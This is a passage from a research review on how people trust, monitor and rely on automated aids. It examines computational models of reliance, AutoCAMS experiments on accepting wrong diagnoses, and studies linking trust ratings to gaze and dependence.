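Gao and Lee's model leaves out perceived risk and workload, although Lee and See's framework includes both. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, include them alongside trust. They call their model hybrid because these three states vary continuously, while the automation is either on or off. Trust changes every second as follows:

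T(k+1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

Here d is 1 when the car is in a construction zone and 0 otherwise, a sets how much of the previous trust carries over, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c allows for a steady trend. If a is 0.98, for example, half the effect of a temporary change in trust remains after 34 seconds. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form, with their own values of a, b and c. The driver uses the automation if trust is above the driver's personal trust threshold, perceived risk is below the risk threshold, or workload is above the workload threshold.

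A trust rating of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the driver's threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, trust alone will not lead the driver to engage the automation, but a high workload still could.

In Jeevanandam and Jain's study, 16 people drove through a simulated city with construction zones and could turn the automation on or off whenever they liked. The simulation paused at intersections so that they could rate their trust, workload and the risk of an accident. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a separate model to each driver. For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model matched whether the automation was on or off at least 80% of the time. Trust and perceived risk accounted for most of the predicted changes. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because the drivers had no second task and supervising the car was probably not demanding enough.

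The 80% figure is easy to reach when drivers seldom change modes. For one driver, the model predicted no changes and still matched the automation's state 90% of the time. Jeevanandam and Jain ran a harder test with the seven drivers whose data the model had fitted well. They estimated the model's parameters for each driver from the first half of the drive and used them to predict the second half. The predictions were over 80% accurate for four drivers, but only 67%, 41% and 36% for the others. For one of the four, the model predicted all three takeovers.

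Jeevanandam and Jain limited the number of parameters by assuming that a driver's trust does not affect their workload and that using the automation does not change their trust. The second assumption removes the feedback central to both Lee and See's framework and Gao and Lee's equations. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the model is untested on the errors that theories of complacency and automation bias are meant to explain. It predicts when drivers will hand over control, but has no variable for whether they keep watching the road.

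### A shared control loop for people and AI

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) uses a diagram to describe a person and an AI system as parts of one control loop. The loop compares the current state of a task with the desired one and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. Both the person and the AI supply information, goals and methods, and actions.

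In Schrills and Franke's model, a good partnership has three qualities. The person and the system have enough correct information between them (input adequacy), their goals and methods do not contradict each other (reference consonance), and each helps the other to act usefully (output operativity). In emergency care, for example, an algorithm might predict a patient's needs from medical records, while a nurse knows that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need extra help. Neither has enough information to plan the care alone.

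People can correct a shortfall in any of these qualities if they notice it. Schrills and Franke give the example of programmers who test and rewrite an AI assistant's suggestions because the assistant has no access to the rest of the project. A complacent programmer would accept the same code because nothing seemed to be missing. The diagram can represent this failure, since correction starts only when someone notices a shortfall. But it does not specify how likely people are to notice one, or how a run of good suggestions would change that likelihood.

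Schrills and Franke present their model as a conceptual framework and design aid rather than a validated predictive theory. They intend it to accommodate theories of trust, situation awareness and workload, not replace them. The model makes no numerical predictions, and they have not fitted it to data.

### Which parts the models need

The table compares how each model treats attention, trust and the weighing of options. The last column lists what mattered most in explaining each model's data.

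| Model | Attention | Trust | Weighing of options | Most important to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Lewandowsky | Enters through task complexity | Learning not to respond does not require it | A learned tendency to respond or not | Learning from experience |
| Gao and Lee | Part of the random variation | Follows belief about the automation | Trust against self-confidence | Thresholds and responsive beliefs |
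| *Automated decision aids* | No separate variable | Compared with the fitted results | Advice against evidence from the display | Direct accumulation as well as advice when the aid was highly reliable |
| Jeevanandam and Jain | No variable | Rated by drivers | Thresholds for trust, risk and workload | Trust or perceived risk for most drivers whose predicted reliance changed |
| Schrills and Franke | Part of gathering information | Left to other theories | Comparison of current and desired states | No data fitted |

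None of the fitted models needed separate components for attention, trust and decision weighting, partly because each was fitted to only some of the relevant behaviour. Participants in the pasteurisation plant experiment chose a control mode, so Gao and Lee could fit the data without predicting where anyone looked. The aircraft task showed the evidence and the advice side by side, so the race model could be limited to how people combined them. A good fit in either case does not show that the omitted components are unimportant in other tasks.

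Trust has the least settled role in these models. Gao and Lee could predict reliance almost as well without giving trust its own inertia, whereas Jeevanandam and Jain needed trust ratings to predict some drivers' choices. In the aircraft experiments, trust was related to how directly people used the advice, but the race model could fit their answers without a trust variable. These results are compatible if people's beliefs about an aid account for much of their reliance on it and trust ratings partly measure those beliefs.

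A combined computational model most clearly lacks an account of attention. It would have to predict when a person looks at the raw data, for example with a rule like SEEV, and update their beliefs and decisions using only the information they take in. Testing it would require gaze recordings, trust ratings and choices from the same people as they use automation that sometimes fails. Jeevanandam and Jain recorded drivers' eye movements but have not yet analysed them, and their automation never failed.

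## Why people accept wrong advice, and how experience changes their checking

Researchers cannot tell from the race model whether a person who follows wrong advice failed to take in the evidence against it or noticed the evidence and believed the computer anyway. Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin has tried to separate these two cases with AutoCAMS, the space-capsule simulation that logs which readings an operator opens before accepting the aid's diagnosis.

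The researchers first worked out which readings an operator needs to confirm or reject each diagnosis. They then scored the operator on the share of these readings opened between the alarm and the first repair order, so someone who opens two of three scores 67%. The score measures how much of this evidence the operator had on the screen, not whether they understood it or whether a sensible operator would have opened every reading.

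The participants were engineering students who had spent about four hours learning the system and diagnosing its faults by hand. The experimenters told them the aid could fail and warned them to check its diagnoses. Anyone who accepted a wrong diagnosis therefore had the knowledge, the information and the instructions to reject it.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis varied widely between experiments. In an early AutoCAMS experiment that Manzey and colleagues review, it was 21%. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found 74% in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, or about 17 of the 23 people whose data they kept.

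Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing one kind of failure makes people more careful about another. During training, half the participants used an aid that gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. The other half trained with an aid that detected all ten. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and encountered 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

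People who had experienced missed alarms in training opened more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of them failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 80% of the others. But the training did not change how people checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings and accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often.

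The laboratory's earlier training research had found the reverse. Experiencing wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not make them look at the system more while the aid was silent. In a later experiment on a similar simulation, people who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to error when the aid misdiagnosed a fault.

Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency potential in relation to a particular automated system. These results suggest that it is narrower than that, because participants became more careful about one function of an aid but not about another. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity, in which people can trust the parts of a system to different degrees, describes this better. The training may also have worked by teaching a habit. Someone who has learned to look around the display whenever nothing is happening will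 catch more silent faults, even if their attitude to the aid has not changed.

Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent, partly because people who made one kind were no more likely to make the other. With a sample of 23, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The training result is stronger evidence, because if training had reduced a general inattentiveness towards the aid, people should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses as well as missed fewer faults.

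Incomplete checking accounted for most of the commission errors. About 80% of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to reject it. During the first nine faults, when the aid was right, they had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among those who later caught the mistake. The remaining 20% had opened all the readings they needed and still ordered the wrong repair.

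### Opening every reading and still accepting the advice

This puzzling group was larger in the experiment in which Manzey and colleagues compared three aids. Forty-two people each used an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of them (43%) accepted. Another 14 people diagnosed the same faults by hand, and only one of them misdiagnosed the fault the aid got wrong, so that fault was not especially hard to diagnose.

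The comparison provides the baseline that Skitka's figure for commission errors lacked. Skitka had concluded that omission errors, at least, came from having an automated aid and not from a general tendency towards complacency, and the Berlin result extends this to commission errors. People with the aid still diagnosed more faults correctly overall, roughly 18.6 out of 19 compared with 17.3 without it. They diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly, while people working by hand averaged about 91%.

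Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. On average, people who accepted it had opened about as many of the necessary readings as people who rejected it. But those who rejected it spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who accepted it spent the same time per reading as they had when the aid was right.

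Manzey and colleagues suggest that these people kept up the routine of clicking but stopped paying attention to what the readings showed. They did not slow down, which fits this explanation, since someone who notices a contradiction will probably stop to think about it. The lack of a slowdown makes careful deliberation unlikely, but it does not rule out that they noticed a strange reading and dismissed it at once because they were convinced the aid was right.

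The effort of checking also mattered. People completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when they could check a diagnosis with two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Users of the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed it, skipped the most steps on these difficult checks. They usually opened the readings but left out the interventions. This is consistent with people checking less when checking takes more work, whether they sensibly judge that the extra checking isn't worth the effort or are just avoiding it.

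### Three explanations for eleven errors

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported an experiment in which they asked participants what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues published it again in 2012 as their second experiment, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. The 88 participants used the most automated aid. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones. Half the participants had also encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

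The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The experimenters then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how the important readings were related. They compared the answers with the click log. Participants who had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly had looked at them without taking in what they showed. Those who accepted the diagnosis even though they could report the contradiction had discounted the contradiction.

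Of the eleven people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. The last person knew the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

On this count, ten of the eleven errors came from the kinds of inattention that Parasuraman and Manzey's model covers, and one came from discounting, which it leaves out. This is the most direct support for the model's explanation of commission errors. But eleven errors are too few to estimate how common discounting is. If we treat these people as a random sample of those who make such errors, the true share due to discounting could plausibly be as high as 40%.

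The recall test has another weakness, because people's memories can change to fit a decision they have just made. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow. The three people who reported a normal flow might never have taken in the true figure, or they might have seen it, accepted the diagnosis and then misremembered it as normal. Recall was much better among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four of whom could not recall all the readings they had checked. But this group had just discovered a contradiction, which would have made the readings easier to remember.

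Pilots showed this kind of false memory in the simulated flights that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on in 1998. When pilots who had shut down an engine after a false fire message later described their decisions, they tended to remember other signs of a fire that had not been there. The researchers called this "phantom memory". A pilot who remembers several signs of fire will think the decision was well founded, and so might learn nothing from the error.

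The two Berlin experiments are more convincing together than separately. Quick discounting of the readings could explain the timing in the first, and altered memories could explain the answers in the second. Looking at the readings without taking them in explains both results, so it is the simpler account of most of the errors that followed a complete check. A stronger test would ask people about the readings before they decided whether to accept the diagnosis, although the question itself might make them pay more attention.

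### Whether success makes people careless

The 88-person experiment also tested the model's two feedback loops, in which success makes people less careful and failure makes them more careful. The table shows how many people in each condition accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier experience of a wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
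| None | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

An earlier failure reduced the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%, as the failure loop predicts. Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it is fragile. Their test gives a p-value of about .02, but a continuity correction, which makes the test stricter when counts are small, raises it to about .05. Even without the correction, the difference would not have been significant if one more person who had experienced an earlier failure had made the error.

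The click data are stronger evidence for the failure loop because they cover many diagnoses from each person. In the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, people who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The difference lasted the whole two-hour session. But an early failure also gives people practice in recognising a wrong diagnosis, which may explain some of the reduction in errors.

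The evidence supported the success loop much less. The loop predicts that people check less as correct diagnoses accumulate, and so make more errors when the aid fails. Without an early failure, people's trust in the aid rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but their checking did not decline significantly. People made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, and those who had not seen the aid fail before made fewer after 20.

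This does not refute the idea of learned carelessness. If the longer run of success had doubled the error rate from 12% to 24%, an experiment with 44 people in each condition would still have failed to find a significant difference about two-thirds of the time. The session also lasted only two hours, and carelessness at work might take months to develop. But if a run of success makes people careless within a session, as the model allows, the click data should have shown some sign of it.

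The three-aid experiment found a decline in checking that looks more like learning than carelessness. Over three blocks of correct diagnoses, people opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as growing efficiency. If the experiment had counted every useful reading, the same behavior would have looked like growing complacency. Bahner and colleagues did score participants on all the relevant readings, which may be one reason their participants appeared to check so much less.

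In the group that experienced an early failure, trust took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed nearly complete even as trust returned. This suggests that one bad experience can affect people's checking for longer than it affects their trust in the aid. In the model's diagram, complacency potential rises again when the automation works well.

### Whether the first failure is special

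Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people respond especially badly the first time automation fails because they don't expect it at all. This matters for safety because an operator of highly reliable equipment may encounter only one failure. The counts in these experiments are small because a person can experience a first failure only once, so each participant provides a single yes-or-no result.

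Bahner and colleagues' experiment provides good evidence for the effect. Among people who had not experienced missed alarms in training, 80% failed to respond to the first silent fault, but only 22% to the second. The second fault was probably not just easier to notice, because the error rate among people who had experienced missed alarms in training was 18% both times. The first group apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm in the main session as the other group had learned from two in training.

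The wrong diagnosis came after both of these missed alarms, but it was the aid's first failure of that kind, and 74% of people accepted it. The surprise therefore seems to depend on the type of failure, and an operator who has coped with one type may be no better prepared for another.

In the early cockpit experiments, people using automation with constant reliability noticed some of its failures but kept missing most of the others, perhaps because they had come to expect a steady rate of failure. These results do not fit a simple first-failure effect.

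Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another one. Participants resolved far fewer conflicts on this first failure than they had when the aid was right. The drop was much smaller for the half who also had a display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side.

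Complacency may not explain the whole drop. The standard radar display shows the aircraft from above, which makes a vertical conflict hard to picture. A controller without the side view might have tried to check the advice and failed, or decided that checking would take too long. The side view also helped controllers answer questions about the traffic, so it may have worked by making the evidence easier to understand rather than by making them more suspicious of the aid.

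### Tiredness and accountability

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, fatigue is one of the temporary conditions that can turn a tendency towards complacency into inattention. The Berlin researchers tested its effect with 32 students. Each used AutoCAMS once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was at night for half the students and during the day for the others.

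The tired students were more careful. At night, they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer to check each diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did. But students also reported more effort at night and responded more slowly to a secondary task.

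The researchers suggest that people who know they are tired try to compensate by checking more, or keep busy to stay awake. Either explanation is plausible for a single night in a laboratory, but these responses would not necessarily help someone who has worked night shifts for years and no longer notices the tiredness. Still, we would expect the opposite result if fatigue simply reduced the attention available for checking, so how people choose to use their attention may matter as much as how much they have.

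The daytime results also offer some support for learned carelessness. The seven students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis checked less and less as the session went on, while the nine who rejected it remained careful. At the critical fault, the first group opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings and the second opened all of them. The success loop may affect some people strongly and others hardly at all, so an average over everyone could hide it. This finding is tentative and needs further research, because the first group had only seven people and the groups were defined by what the students did at the end.

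Employers can deliberately introduce accountability. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that people can avoid some of these errors when they have a reason to try. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to people not taking information into account and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better than their own. Only that belief involves discounting information, so their explanation is broader than one based on attention alone.

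Making people more accountable does not have a consistent effect. In the 1998 study of pilots, making them accountable made no significant difference, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, varied their instructions to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable. When the diagnostic aid first failed, people diagnosed and managed the fault significantly worse, and the instructions produced few differences.

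One explanation is that professional pilots already feel responsible for their flights, so an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling, but this explains Clegg and colleagues' result less easily. Another is that accountability encourages people to check but does not make them take in what they see. It would then prevent errors caused by skipped readings and have less effect on errors caused by looking without seeing. None of these experiments separated the two, but an AutoCAMS experiment with accountable and unaccountable groups could.

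### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Parasuraman and Manzey's model traces omission and commission errors to the same neglect of information. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) directly compared the automation failures that can lead to each. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control task with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Earlier comparisons had been hard to interpret because people had different expectations about the two failures.

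Wrong advice and missing advice both made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Since both groups had the same experience until the failure, they should have been equally complacent when it happened. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from how they responded to the failure.

Attention may still have mattered. A person given a wrong diagnosis already has an answer, so they have less reason to keep examining the readings than when an expected diagnosis fails to appear and they must find the answer themselves. An attentional account can therefore explain the result if it includes how advice affects the search for evidence. But the wrong diagnosis may also have changed how people interpreted the evidence they found, which would be a bias in the decision rather than in attention. Wickens and colleagues treat missing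 advice as exposing complacency and wrong advice as exposing automation bias.

The size of the difference also depends on the task. In line with this result, Skitka's students made more errors with wrong directions than with missing alerts. But in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the untrained group missed the first silent fault about as often as participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Missing advice is probably less harmful when people can tell that it is missing. People in the 2015 experiment could notice that they had a fault to diagnose and no diagnosis, but a silent fault in AutoCAMS gives the operator no sign that anything is missing.

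Omission errors may have several causes, as Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 for alerting systems, including those used in health care. For example, when software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, a radiologist might search an unmarked area less carefully and fail to see a tumour there. Another might notice a faint shape in the same area but decide that it is harmless because the software has not marked it. Both miss the cancer, but telling radiologists to search the whole image would help only the first, because the second had already seen the shape and misjudged it.

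The second radiologist gave too much weight to the lack of an alert from the computer, which is discounting in an omission error. The Berlin experiments tested for discounting only in commission errors, so they don't show how often it occurs in omission errors. The example also makes it risky to assume, as the founding studies did, that people who fail to act on a problem when the automation gives no alert didn't notice it.

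The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* contrasts most clearly with AutoCAMS, because the medical experts who accepted wrong AI advice had already judged the samples correctly. The experiment's 7% figure probably understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when given wrong advice, since the total presumably includes cases where the advice was right or the expert's first judgement was wrong.

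The experts who deferred to the AI may have acted reasonably. An expert who is unsure about a sample has some reason to move towards the answer of a system that is usually right, even though this will sometimes turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. To decide whether the experts gave the advice too much weight, we would need to know how confident they were and how often the AI was right on similar samples.

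AutoCAMS gives people much less reason for such doubts, because its readings always unequivocally contradict a wrong diagnosis and the participants had learned to interpret them. Someone who took in the readings therefore had little reason to believe the aid. This makes the simulation good for detecting inattention, but it may also explain why only one of the eleven errors came from discounting. Discounting could be far more common in work such as pathology, where the evidence is often ambiguous.

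## Whether trust determines monitoring and reliance

Both combined models depend on trust changing what people do. Parasuraman and Manzey predict that people who trust automation more will look at the raw data less, and Lee and See predict that they will rely on the automation more. Missed failures alone cannot confirm either prediction, so researchers have to ask people how much they trust the automation and compare their answers with where they look and what they do.

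### Trust and where people look

Early studies disagreed about whether people who trust automation more monitor it less. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no link between rated trust and monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two experiments in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. People who trusted the automation more monitored it worse, but this link appeared only when the researchers pooled data from the two experiments. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, seems to report the same experiments and so to add no independent support.

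Pooling gives a larger sample, but reliability may explain the result. In both experiments, trust rose and monitoring got worse as the automation became more reliable. Suppose people with a 90% reliable system rate their trust at about 50 out of 100 and look at the system 20 times a minute, while people with a 99% reliable system rate their trust at about 80 and look 10 times. Even if trust is unrelated to looking within each group, people who report more trust will look less often in the combined data, because reliability affects both trust and looking.

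Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the published correlations between trust ratings and monitoring and obtained −.31, which means the two measures share a little under 10% of their variation. The average combines only three correlations, two apparently from the same 35 people and the third from Muir and Moray's six participants. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.55 to slightly above zero.

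Patton left out a fourth correlation, from a study by Pak and colleagues, which would have weakened the average to −.14. The study's 45 participants could open more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, and those who trusted the automation more opened it more often (a correlation of .35). Patton excluded the study because clicking and reading take more effort than a glance. That is a fair distinction, but opening the information is the closest of the four behaviours to verifying a decision aid's advice, which is what matters for commission errors.

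Eye-tracking experiments from one research group support the link between trust and monitoring more consistently. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and separated trust by Lee and See's three bases. People with higher performance-based trust, which rests on what the automation does, looked at the automated monitoring task less often. Trust based on how the automation works, or on why its designers built it, showed no such relationship.

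Performance-based trust is close to a simple belief about reliability. Someone who thinks failures are rare has less reason to monitor the machine, whether or not they feel comfortable with it, so the rational view of monitoring predicts the same result. If a broader attitude of trust guided monitoring, we might expect the other two bases of trust to have some influence too.

In *Automation to Autonomy*, the same group (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) then studied changes over time. Over three sessions, 75 people tracked a target while a signalling system that was right 70% of the time helped them monitor another display. Performance-based trust rose across the sessions, and people looked at the monitoring display less. The combined models predict this pattern, but the two changes may have had separate causes. People may have trusted the system more because they got used to it, and looked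 less because they learned to read the display faster. In the Berlin experiment with 88 participants, trust rose while checking stayed almost flat, so rising trust does not always bring less checking.

Monitoring can also affect trust. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed twice, with one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not.

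Both combined models assume that people count an unnoticed failure as a success, and Foroughi and colleagues' result fits that assumption. In studies that measure trust only at the end, people who rarely look may give high ratings because they missed the failure. Those ratings would then correlate with less looking even if trust had no effect on where anyone looked. To show that trust came first, researchers need ratings from before the failure.

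### Using gaze to measure trust

Some researchers use eye movements to measure trust, because an eye tracker records continuously, whereas a questionnaire interrupts the task and captures trust at only one moment. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of well or badly calibrated trust in people's eye movements during a simulated alarm task. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, although by Patton's figures it explains only about 10% of the variation in trust.

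Researchers usually take more looking at the automation to mean less trust in it. Kohn and colleagues' 2021 guide, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, points out that this is in effect a measure of monitoring. It therefore cannot help test whether trust affects monitoring. If a researcher scores frequent lookers as distrustful, then distrustful people look more often by definition, and the result would support the combined models whatever people did.

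Comparing gaze with separate trust ratings avoids the circularity, but the two measures do not always agree. Patton describes two experiments in which people spent less time looking at the automated task when workload increased. Trust ratings did not change in Zhang and Yang's experiment and fell in Karpinsky and colleagues'. A researcher with only the gaze data would have concluded that trust rose in both.

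The rule also depends on which part of the scene the researcher counts. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust scanned the areas relevant to driving more often, while those with high trust spent longer watching videos. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust across manual*, a simulator study with 34 people, those with higher trust looked longer and more often at the displays inside the car. Both results make sense if trusting drivers take their eyes off the road. However, a researcher who counted looks at the displays as checks on the automation would classify the trusting drivers in the second study as distrustful.

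Eye-movement patterns are no easier to interpret. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard it was to predict which display a person would look at next. People with higher performance-based trust moved their eyes more randomly. The study reanalysed data from Sato's experiments, so it adds detail about the earlier participants but does not repeat the finding with new ones. In the near-perfect automation study, people who detected the false alarm had a more complex scanning pattern around the time it occurred, and detection was associated with falling trust. An irregular pattern may therefore accompany either high or low trust, depending on the task and the moment.

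### Trust and reliance across people

Trust also predicts reliance only weakly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In an earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, the average correlation was .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71.

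Small samples explain some of that range. The .71 came from six people, and even with 25 people, a true correlation of .15 could easily appear as anything from −.26 to .51. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because Patton also lists a correlation of −.22 from 98 people and one of .44 from 120. The average also depends heavily on one paper by Chien and colleagues, which supplied five of the 25 correlations and about half the participants, if each correlation's sample is counted separately.

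Three of the negative correlations come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, even though Lee's equations tracked people's reliance well over time. Both results are possible because the correlations compare different people, while the equations track changes within each person. Suppose one operator rates their trust at 8 before a fault and 6 after it, and cuts their use of the automation from 50% to 30% of the time. Another goes from 5 to 3 and cuts their use from 70% to 50%. Both rely on the automation less when their trust falls, but the more trusting operator uses it less both before and after the fault. A correlation across people would therefore suggest that trust reduces reliance, even though each operator relied on the automation more when they trusted it more.

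Self-confidence could produce this pattern, because an operator who trusts the automation may trust their own skill even more. In Patton's own experiments, which used a simulated warehouse and a ship-detection task, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence, as Lee and See's framework and Gao and Lee's equations predict. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 8 may reflect no more trust than another's 6.

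Trust and reliance look more strongly related when researchers vary the automation's reliability, since higher reliability raises both. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. This is compatible with reliability affecting trust and trust affecting behaviour, because an effect usually weakens when it passes through an intermediate step. It is equally compatible with people basing both their reliance and their trust ratings on what they see the aid do.

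Some studies try to separate these possibilities with mediation analysis, which tests whether the effect of reliability on behaviour shrinks once the researcher accounts for trust. Patton cites three in which trust seemed to account for part of the effect. But the experimenters assigned only reliability, not trust, so any third factor that affected both trust and behaviour, such as how quickly a participant noticed errors, could make trust look like the intermediate cause.

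*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link between trust and reliance among 17 US Army aviators. In a simulation with four simultaneous tasks, the aviators could hand any task to the automation, and a prompt sometimes suggested that they do so. They rated their general propensity to trust automation before the session and their trust in this system after each of four trials. Neither rating predicted how long they kept the automation on. They also used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

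The kind of task had a much clearer effect. Aviators handed over fuel management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. These results suggest that people delegate the tasks that need constant attention, whatever they think of the automation.

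With 17 people, though, a simple comparison across participants would have a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was very strong, above about .6. The trials lasted five minutes each, which gave the aviators little time to learn how reliable the automation was. The study is therefore stronger evidence against trust being the dominant influence in this task than against it having a modest effect.

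### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

People can rely on a warning aid in two ways. They can act when it gives an alert, as when they leave a building because a smoke detector sounds, or carry on as normal when it gives none. Researchers call the first compliance and often use "reliance" for only the second. Compliance can lead to commission errors, while carrying on because there is no alert can lead to omission errors.

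In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) distinguished acting on an aid's alerts from depending on the absence of alerts. In their experiment on drone collisions, 68 people monitored drones with a warning aid. Some versions of the aid were prone to misses and others to false alarms, and the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Both kinds reduced trust by a similar amount. But people acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and depended on the absence of alerts more often when it was prone to false alarms.

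Their behaviour was sensible, because when an aid often misses collisions but seldom raises false alarms, people have good reason to believe its alerts and doubt its silences. A single trust score cannot represent this, because the scores were about equally low for both kinds of aid even though people behaved differently with each. Lee and See could reply that people trusted the alerts and the silences to different degrees, which would fit the AutoCAMS training results, but the researchers would then have to measure the two kinds of trust separately.

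In a talk on the same experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025) reports that trust mediated the effect of the aid's errors on whether people acted on its alerts, but not on whether they relied on its silence. Trust would then explain commission errors better than omission errors. This fits poorly with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which gives both errors the same explanation.

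The difference may arise because people must choose whether to act on an alert or ignore it, while silence usually gives them nothing to decide. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that an aid's errors can affect behaviour through trust only when the person faces a noticeable choice and takes some risk by depending on the aid. A person can depend on an aid's silence for an hour without ever deciding to, so trust may have less influence on that behaviour.

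### Questionnaires about complacency

If some people are inclined to be complacent with any automation, a questionnaire might identify them before they start work. In Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's 1993 questionnaire on complacency potential, people rate how much they agree with statements about familiar technology, such as whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Most of the statements concern trust, so it is another way to test whether trusting people monitor less.

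The results have been inconsistent. One reported correlation with monitoring, −.42, appeared only after the researchers split participants into high and low scorers at the median. This is weak evidence, because the split discards most of the differences between scores and gives the researchers another chance to find a significant result. The correlation also conflicts with the figures Lee and See cite, in which high scorers detected far more failures than low scorers.

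*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of complacency research, describes a 2001 experiment in which forty students managed fuel, tracked a target by hand and watched an automated system for failures over two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored high on complacency potential monitored the automation less well, but they also tracked the target less well. Complacency about the automation should not have harmed their manual tracking, and might have improved it by freeing attention. The students' complacency scores also correlated with their scores on questionnaires about everyday mental lapses (.71) and proneness to boredom (.60). In this sample, the complacency questionnaire may have picked out students who were generally inattentive.

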